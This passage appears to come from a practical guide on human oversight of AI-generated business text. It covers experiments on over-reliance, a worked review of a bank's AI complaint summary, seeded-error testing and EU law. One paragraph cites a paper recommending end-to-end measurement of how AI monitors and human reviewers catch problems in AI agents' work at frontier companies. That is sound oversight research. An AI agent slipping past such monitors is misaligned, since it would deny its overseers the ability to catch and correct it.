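Another approach is to make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to wait 30 seconds, click a button to see the suggestion, or make their own choice first, which they could then revise. The analysis covered 199 people, some of whom did the task without AI.

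When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people chose it 64 percent of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately, and 48 percent of the time in the three designs that delayed it. On these questions, the delay raised the rate of choosing the right ingredient from 8 to 27 percent, but people without AI chose it 49 percent of the time. Across all questions, people with AI were more accurate than those without it, because its suggestions were usually right.

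The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than waiting half a minute. But writing down a view first also gives a reviewer a list to compare with the AI's text.

Asking people to reflect after they have seen the AI's work looks less promising. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, including an analysis of product reviews. Three of the plans contained an error that carried over into the draft. Before their final assessment, some people had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if its most important step changed or failed, and some did both. The rest only clicked "Proceed".

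People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who answered the what-if question. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively, but no group did significantly better than the people who clicked "Proceed". An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks linked the assumptions exercise to less accurate feedback than no exercise. Participants found the what-if question more helpful.

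In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people also tended to prefer and trust the designs they did worse with when the AI was wrong. A firm therefore shouldn't choose a review tool by asking its reviewers which one they like.

Slowing people down isn't useful in itself. Collins (2025), in *The study that just won’t die*, criticises a business article for recommending hard-to-read fonts to help people find errors in transcripts. The claim goes back to a 2007 study of students, and Collins considers the evidence against it overwhelming. Even useful friction may stop working. In UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction*, Gosline warns that people soon get used to friction and that firms need to vary it. This is plausible, but the Accenture experiment didn't test it.

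### Eight steps

The research supports some parts of a sensible review procedure better than others.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. State what the automated checks did and did not cover | Indirect, from experiments with labelled headlines |
| 2. Form a view before reading the AI's text | An experiment with pictures of meals |
| 3. Trace the main claims to their sources | Several experiments, mostly with members of the public |
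| 4. Recompute the key figures | Professional practice |
| 5. Look for omissions | The Accenture experiment if a tool lists them, otherwise professional practice |
| 6. Look for evidence against the conclusion | Weak, since what-if questions did not help with writing tasks |
| 7. Judge tone and fairness | Professional practice |
| 8. Record the decision and the reason | Professional practice |

The Government of British Columbia's *How to review generative AI outputs* tells public employees to check names, dates, numbers, quotations and citations, and to look for contradictions, confidential details and stereotypes. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for researchers who use AI to review scientific literature, lets AI propose figures but requires a person to check them. It also asks researchers to record where each claim came from and which decisions people made.

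A step can be worth taking without experimental evidence. Counting complaints, for example, will obviously expose a wrong total. But no one has tested whether reviewers given a list of steps will carry them out properly, or whether an hour is enough for all eight.

### An hour with the complaint summary

Managers will use the bank's summary to decide whether to move staff away from card payments, so the reviewer should first find out what the software has already checked. She spends two minutes writing at the top of her notes that the summary passed a check for abusive language, but that nothing has tested its figures, completeness or fairness.

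She then spends ten minutes forming a view without opening the summary. She reads 20 randomly chosen complaints, six of which are about card payments and five about a new account fee. She remembers the angry calls, so she writes down that card complaints have probably risen. She also lists the problems that management would need to know about even if only one customer reported them: fraud, a large loss, or a customer seeing someone else's data. Each complaint had only a 1 percent chance of being in her sample, so she can conclude very little from finding none of these problems there.

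The summary makes 15 factual claims. Participants in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* took about four minutes per verdict, and at that pace the whole hour would go on tracing claims. She allows 12 minutes and picks the three that matter most:

- Card complaints fell by a third.
- Older customers naturally find technology difficult and mainly want reassurance.
- Most complaints about branch closures came from two towns.

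She asks the software for the complaints behind each claim and reads those instead of asking it to explain its claims. The claim about the two towns is correct. For the claim about older customers, the software produces three real complaints from people in their seventies who could not log in to the app. These show that some older customers had trouble, but three are too few to establish what older customers mainly want. To check the trend in card payments, she has to count the complaints.

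Counting the complaints takes ten minutes. Of the 120 complaints in the database from customers over 70, 78 were about the fee and 14 were about difficulty using the app.

| | First month | Second month | Third month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card complaints, by date received | 140 | 170 | 210 |
| Card complaints, by date closed | 132 | 168 | 195 |
| Card payments, millions | 2.0 | 2.05 | 2.1 |
| Complaints received per million payments | 70 | 83 | 100 |

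Card complaints rose by half, from 140 to 210. The bank's file listed the newest month first, and the model read the months in the wrong order, so it reported a fall of a third. The claim looked precise because the arithmetic was correct for a fall from 210 to 140. The choice of date changes the totals but not the direction of the change.

To look for omissions, she goes back to her list of serious problems and searches the database for each one. A ten-minute search for phrases such as "someone else's" and "another customer" brings up 24 complaints. Most are about payments that went to the wrong account, but in one, a customer reports that the app showed her another person's statements. The reviewer tells the bank's data protection team without waiting for the management meeting.

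She could also have asked a second model what the summary left out, but she would have had to check its suggestions carefully. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, found that a panel of models confirmed only 6.1 percent of suspected omissions. Confirming an omission requires judging what the note should have contained.

Next, she spends six minutes looking for evidence against both the original conclusion and her own new one. More card payments would produce more complaints, but payments grew by only 5 percent. She finds that 45 of the third month's complaints arrived in the two days after a payment system failed. Without them, the total is 165, still 18 percent higher than in the first month. The figures don't support moving staff away from card payments. They also don't strongly support hiring more staff, because part of the rise came from a single failure.

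She has five minutes to check tone and fairness. British Columbia's guidance suggests asking whether the wording relies on assumptions or generalisations about a group. The remark about older customers does, so she compares complaints from customers over 70 with those from younger customers. About 12 percent of complaints in each group mention difficulty with the app. She replaces the remark with a statement that 78 of the 120 complaints from customers over 70 were about the fee. She also makes sure that no quotation identifies a customer.

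In the last five minutes, she records her decision:

> I rejected the draft and attached a corrected version. Card complaints rose from 140 to 210 by date received, but the draft had the months in reverse. Of the 210 complaints, 45 followed a system failure. I added a complaint about another customer's statements and reported it to data protection. I also replaced a generalisation about older customers with counts. I traced 3 of the 15 claims but not the other 12.

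The final sentence stops the next reader from assuming that a person has checked everything. The bank can also see from the reasons what to fix, starting with the order of the months in the file. If the bank has the model write a new version, someone needs to check the changed passages, because the model could introduce new errors while correcting old ones.

An hour is far too long for most of the bank's texts. Accenture similarly varies the effort, according to Stackpole. Its project owners answer four questions about risk, and it adds oversight where the risk is high. For a letter about a refund, a reviewer with ten minutes could use the customer's record to write down the amount she expects, then compare it with the letter. She could also check that the letter answers every point the customer raised and read it once for tone. She can skip the search for evidence against the conclusion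 unless the letter refuses the refund.

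## How can a firm tell whether its human review works?

The reviewer of the complaint summary found a reversed trend, a missing complaint and a stereotype. The imaginary bank doesn't know how many problems she missed, so it can't calculate the share she caught. It can estimate how well its reviewers work by counting their rejections, planting errors, or having two people review the same document, but each of these methods can make poor review look good.

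### Too few rejections

In *You Won't Get GenAI Right If You Get Human Oversight Wrong* (2025), the consulting firm BCG advises companies to compare how often reviewers reject AI answers with how often the answers were wrong in testing. In its example, a firm expects 20 percent of answers to be wrong, but its reviewers flag only 5 percent. Even if every flag is correct, they have caught only a quarter of the expected errors. The share of wrong answers that reviewers catch can't exceed the rejection rate divided by the error rate.

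This is only an upper limit, so a firm can use it to detect poor review but not to confirm that review is good. The table shows four invented teams that each review 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong.

| What the team does | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Rejection rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects only wrong answers, but misses most | 50 | 0 | 5% | 25% |
| Rejects one answer in 20 at random | 10 | 40 | 5% | 5% |
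| Rejects one answer in five at random | 40 | 160 | 20% | 20% |
| Checks carefully | 180 | 20 | 20% | 90% |

The last two teams match the expected rate exactly, although one of them reads none of the drafts. If the bank made 20 percent a target, reviewers could meet it by rejecting good drafts.

A low rejection rate doesn't always mean that reviewers are missing many errors. BCG points out that the gap may come from the AI system's performance instead. If customers ask easier questions than the testers did, and only 6 percent of answers are wrong, then reviewers who reject 5 percent may be catching nearly all the errors. An expert could test this by rechecking 100 randomly chosen answers that the reviewers accepted. If all the rejections were correct, about 16 of the 100 would be wrong if the error rate were still 20 percent, and about one if it had fallen to 6 percent.

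The bank also has to decide what counts as a rejection. Some reviewers correct a wrong figure and send the letter. If the software records a corrected draft as accepted, the bank's most careful reviewers will seem to approve everything.

A firm cannot rely on asking reviewers how sure they are, because the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied were usually confident even when they missed a defect. In the researchers' preliminary study with 12 people, users realised only afterwards that they had accepted plausible output without checking it thoroughly.

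### False bombs in real luggage

BCG also suggests seeded errors, known mistakes that a firm places in the review queue to see whether reviewers find them. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years. Their software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the false item.

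*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analyses 1,199,838 of these tests, which 728 screeners took over four years at a European airport. The software inserted a fake threat into 2.9 percent of images, and the screeners knew it was monitoring them.

The researchers wanted to know how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is usually acceptable for a first indication. If a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

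| Reliability | Tests needed per screener, first half-year | Tests needed per screener, eighth half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The numbers doubled because the screeners' average score rose above 90 percent, which left little room for differences between them. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90 percent.

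The airport also hired people to try to smuggle prohibited items through security, and screeners who did better on the false images were more likely to catch these real items. Screeners caught 79 percent of them on average. If a typical screener caught that share, one whose test score was a standard deviation higher would catch roughly 85 percent. But screeners caught a larger share of the false images than of the real items. A reviewer who finds 90 percent of seeded errors may likewise find a smaller share of the real ones.

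The study had no comparison group of screeners who worked without false images, so it can't show whether the tests made anyone more vigilant. BCG claims that alerting reviewers to the seeded errors they missed is "often enough" to keep them careful, but offers no data. There is therefore better evidence that seeded errors measure reviewers' performance than that they improve it.

### Planting errors in letters and reports

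The bank should base its seeded errors on mistakes its AI has made, such as months in the wrong order, an omitted complaint about privacy, or a politely worded stereotype. It should also report a separate catch rate for each type. If every seeded error is a wrong total, reviewers can get a perfect score and still miss omissions.

Someone should first confirm that a reviewer could find each planted error with the sources and time available. The error also has to look natural. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research that found about a third of one airport's false images looked unrealistic. Similarly, a false sentence that a colleague types into a draft may stand out because its style is noticeably different. Having the model write the false sentence would avoid this difference in style.

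Placing seeded errors at random in the ordinary queue keeps reviewers from predicting them. The software needs to hold each seeded document after the reviewer's decision and restore the correct text so that the error never reaches a customer, especially when the reviewer has missed it and approved the document.

Reviewers should know that the bank runs tests, but not which documents it uses for them. The airport did this and gave immediate feedback. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once they learn from the system that it contains no false threat. A reviewer could make the same mistake if she flags a figure and is told that it wasn't a test. The bank should therefore add that the figure may be a real error.

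The bank also needs some documents it knows are correct. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by flagging everything. The airport's system couldn't measure false alarms properly because its counts included bags that screeners had rejected for legitimate reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid.

The main difficulty is the small number of tests. Under the earlier plan, the bank's staff review 450 medium-risk letters a month. Seeding 3 percent of them gives 13 or 14 tests a month. If three people share the work, each will have had about 18 tests after four months and will need nearly two years to reach 100.

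The Spearman–Brown formula, which fitted the airport data well, predicts how reliability changes with the number of tests. If a set of tests has reliability *r*, a set *k* times as long has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Given a reliability of 0.7 for 100 tests, the formula predicts about 0.30 for 18 tests. If the bank's reviewers differ from each other about as much as the screeners did, 70 percent of the variation in their scores would be due to luck, and it would be unfair to reward or punish them for those scores.

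The bank can still estimate how well the team does as a whole. If the three reviewers together find 42 of 60 seeded errors, the team probably catches between 57 and 80 percent of such errors. That estimate is precise enough to reveal a serious problem.

BCG warns that too many tests reduce the time AI saves, while too few may not affect reviewers. At 3 percent, reviewing the tests takes little time. Writing convincing errors probably takes more, and the bank has to keep writing new ones because reviewers will remember the old ones and may tell each other about them.

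### Two reviewers and twenty errors

Seeded errors are artificial, but the bank can also estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. For example, two reviewers, Ana and Ben, check the same report independently. Ana finds 12 errors and Ben finds 10. Six of these are on both lists, so together they have found 16 different errors.

Ben found six of Ana's 12 errors, which suggests that he finds about half of all errors. If the ten he found are half, the report has 20 errors, and both reviewers missed four of them. In general, if Ana finds *a* errors, Ben finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is *ab* / *m*. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and count how many fish in the next catch have marks.

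The method assumes that an error Ana found is no easier for Ben to find than any other, which is rarely true. If the report also omitted ten important complaints that neither of them would think to look for, their lists would not change and the formula would still give 20. But the report would have 30 errors, and they would have missed 14 of them.

The estimate can be just as bad when each reviewer has some chance of finding every error. Suppose a report has ten obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and each reviewer has a 90 percent chance of finding each obvious error and a 10 percent chance of finding each subtle one. On average, each reviewer will find 11 errors, and 8.3 will be on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 15, half the true number. The overlap looks reassuringly large because both reviewers found most of the obvious errors.

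Dividing the work can make the estimate too high. If Ana checks figures while Ben checks tone, they will find few of the same errors even if they miss nothing. An item wrongly listed as an error can also inflate the estimate, so a third person should confirm each item on both lists. The estimate from a single report is very uncertain. If Ana and Ben had found five errors in common, the formula would have given 24, and with seven it would have given 17. The bank would get a better estimate by combining many reports.

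A firm can check how far to trust the result by planting errors. If the bank plants ten omissions in reports that both people review, and neither finds more than one, its estimate of omissions is probably much too low.

### Testing the whole process

Reviewers can score well even when the process as a whole misses many toxic letters. Suppose the bank inserts 100 toxic test letters before its automated toxicity check. The check flags 70 and sends them to reviewers, who stop 63. The reviewers caught 90 percent of the letters they saw, but the whole process stopped only 63 percent. If the bank had put the test letters directly in the reviewers' queue, it would have measured only the reviewers' catch rate.

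*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends this kind of measurement for companies that use AI agents in their own research, where AI monitors do most of the reviewing and pass suspicious activity to people. It argues for measuring how reliably the whole system catches problems, accounting for activity that no monitor covers, monitors that fail, and people who overlook problems in what they are shown. The paper reports that nobody has yet run, or at least published, a comparable test of the human reviewers.

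### Review that exists only on paper

A low catch rate doesn't explain why reviewers miss errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes that people can oversee AI effectively only if they meet four conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists these as causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In an office, this means reviewers must be able to change the outcome, have the information they need, be in a fit state to use it, and want to find errors. The bank can undermine all four conditions even if its review policy stays the same.

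Efficiency targets give reviewers a reason not to find errors. BCG observes that firms often set these targets before they know how long proper review takes, and managers then pass the pressure on. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly. Suppose a report used to take a bank four hours to write, and a tool now drafts it in three minutes. If checking the draft takes an hour, the bank saves about three hours. If it has budgeted for a saving of four hours, the reviewer can meet her target only by skipping the check.

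The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took a little extra effort. People with favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer wrong suggestions.

Many firms make it harder to challenge an AI output than to accept it. BCG describes reviewers who must go through tedious administrative steps to challenge an answer because colleagues assume that the system is right. Some systems offer no way to report an error, and some organisations may require users to accept the output. BCG recommends a "report" button and a clear plan for handling reports. If a firm deliberately plants errors in drafts, it can ask the reviewers who approved those drafts whether they missed the error or noticed it but decided that rejecting the draft wasn't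 worth the trouble, a problem that more training won't fix.

Reviewers may also lack the knowledge to judge a text. BCG says, for example, that a skilled claims adjuster should review a tool for insurance claims. BCG's *When a Human in the Loop Is Not Enough* (2025), by its chief executive, Christoph Schweizer, gives the similar example of an accountant reviewing medical test results. A junior employee at the bank might check every figure in a compensation letter without realising that the letter misstates the bank's legal duty.

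Adding people to a review can make it less clear who is responsible. Gaube and colleagues used their framework to analyse AI in hiring and found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the work to the other. If the bank requires two people to sign each report, it should specify what each of them checks.

American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a survey in which the information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 American bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias came first with 34 percent, followed by misaligned incentives (27 percent) and a skills gap (21 percent). The survey collected opinions rather than measuring risk, and its categories overlap. For example, Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer suggests that people whose employer rewards speed will probably defer to the AI, which would look like automation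 bias but come from an incentive.

### Remedies for bored reviewers

The same article lists ways to keep reviewers alert. Most come from Leigh Coney, a consultant, and one from Patrick Hall of George Washington University. American Banker presents them as advice and doesn't name a bank that has tried them, so the evidence for them is thin.

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Plant errors and share the results anonymously with the team | Airport data support seeded errors as a measure, but not the effect of sharing results |
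| Audit outputs for errors that reviewers missed | Audits have exposed missed items in other fields, but whether they make reviewers more careful is untested |
| Have reviewers rate their confidence before and after checking | The programming study found many confident mistakes, but did not test whether such ratings help |
| Rotate reviews among teams | No test reported |
| Appoint a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for failures of verification | No test reported |
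| Bring in outside experts from time to time | No test reported of the effect on regular reviewers |
| Give reviewers ownership of the work | No test reported |

Rotating reviewers may bring in people who aren't yet used to the tool, but it could also do harm by sending a letter about compensation to a team that knows nothing about the subject. The screeners in the airport study usually changed position about every 20 minutes, but the researchers didn't compare them with screeners who stayed in one position.

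The bank could test some of these ideas itself by randomly assigning half its documents to the usual team and half to a rotating one, planting the same errors in both sets, and comparing the catch rates. It could use the same design to test whether reviewers find more errors with 20 minutes per letter instead of 10.

### The SCHUFA judgment

For some decisions, the quality of human review is also a legal question. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm might hope to avoid this rule by having an employee approve the software's recommendations.

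The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) makes that less certain. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

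The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan. The judges also worried that consumers would be less protected if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain how it had calculated the score and the lender wouldn't know. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. It also requires safeguards, which can include the right to have a person intervene.

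The judgment classified the credit score as a decision and did not set out what a bank employee must do for a review to count. The outcome depended on the factual finding that low scores nearly always led to refusal, as a commentary published on Verfassungsblog (2023) emphasises. BCG summarises the case more loosely, as a finding that people who seemed to decide on credit had relied solely on scores.

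At the imaginary bank, a reviewer's signature may be weak evidence of human review if the result always follows the software. Suppose a tool recommends whether to compensate each customer, and staff follow it in 99 percent of cases. They may be rubber-stamping, or the recommendations may be right 99 percent of the time. The bank can't tell which from the override rate, but it can find out by planting wrong recommendations and checking whether staff catch them. Article 22 is unlikely to apply to the complaint summary, because the summary doesn't decide anything about a particular customer.

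### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses human oversight more directly, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) give examples of these systems from education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

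These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reports both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Many business text tools will remain outside Article 14 even then, because the Act classifies systems mainly by what firms use them for. Summarising complaints for managers, drafting marketing copy and rewording letters are not on its list of high-risk uses. Article 14 could well cover a tool that summarises loan applicants' finances so that a bank can judge their creditworthiness.

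Article 14 also doesn't specify how well oversight has to work. Reviewers may know about automation bias and still not resist it, just as the medical students ignored a prominent warning about ChatGPT. Langer and colleagues contrast two ways to test compliance. With a checklist, an auditor could confirm that reviewers have been trained and told about over-reliance, and that the system has a stop button. In an empirical test, researchers would record whether reviewers noticed and corrected bad outputs while working with the system for a set period.

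The checklist takes few resources, but a firm could pass it with reviewers who catch nothing. The empirical test measures whether reviewers catch problems, but it requires expertise that small firms may not have, and its results may not carry over to another task or a later version of the system. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

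*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that efforts to prevent automation bias may also lead people to reject correct outputs, and that Article 14 of the Act gives providers a reason to prefer this mistake. The preference makes sense if the purpose is to limit risks from AI, but it doesn't help a customer when a suspicious reviewer rejects their valid claim.

### Does human oversight excuse bad systems?

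Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms in government (Green, 2021). He argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

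Green's argument also applies to companies. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him on Gmail's spam-protection algorithm, where human overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. Managers at the imaginary bank might justify approving a summarising tool that often gets trends wrong by saying that "a person checks everything", then allow that person ten minutes per summary and discipline her when a false trend gets through. Schweizer advises holding users, not the AI, accountable for decisions. This is meant to prevent excuses, but here it would punish the person with the least control over the process.

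Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, add that the phrase "human in the loop" can make a system sound safe without anyone having to show what the human achieves. They cite a review of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, while there were gains in tasks that involved creating something. Working together also tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. Adding a reviewer can therefore make results worse, so the bank should count the errors its reviewers introduce as well as those they remove.

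Gaube and colleagues defend human oversight, but they accept that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, and that in some cases nobody could do the job. They argue that oversight should be judged by whether it reduces harm, and that it needs several layers. For example, a reviewer corrects one summary, a developer who sees the same error in ten summaries fixes the tool, and a compliance officer can demand changes. This spreads responsibility to people who can address the cause.

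The reply to Green's objection holds only if the firm measures the results of its review. Human review worked well in the GitHub study, but a different team with different texts and less time may not do as well. The objection is strongest against a firm that has a review policy but has never estimated its reviewers' catch rate.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process. A private bank has no such process, but it can still require the evidence before adopting a system. It could plant false trends in 60 old summaries and give them to the people who will do the reviews, with the same time limit they will have on the job. If the reviewers catch 30 percent of the false trends in ten minutes and 80 percent in an hour,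 the bank has to pay for the hour or stop using the summaries to decide where staff should work.
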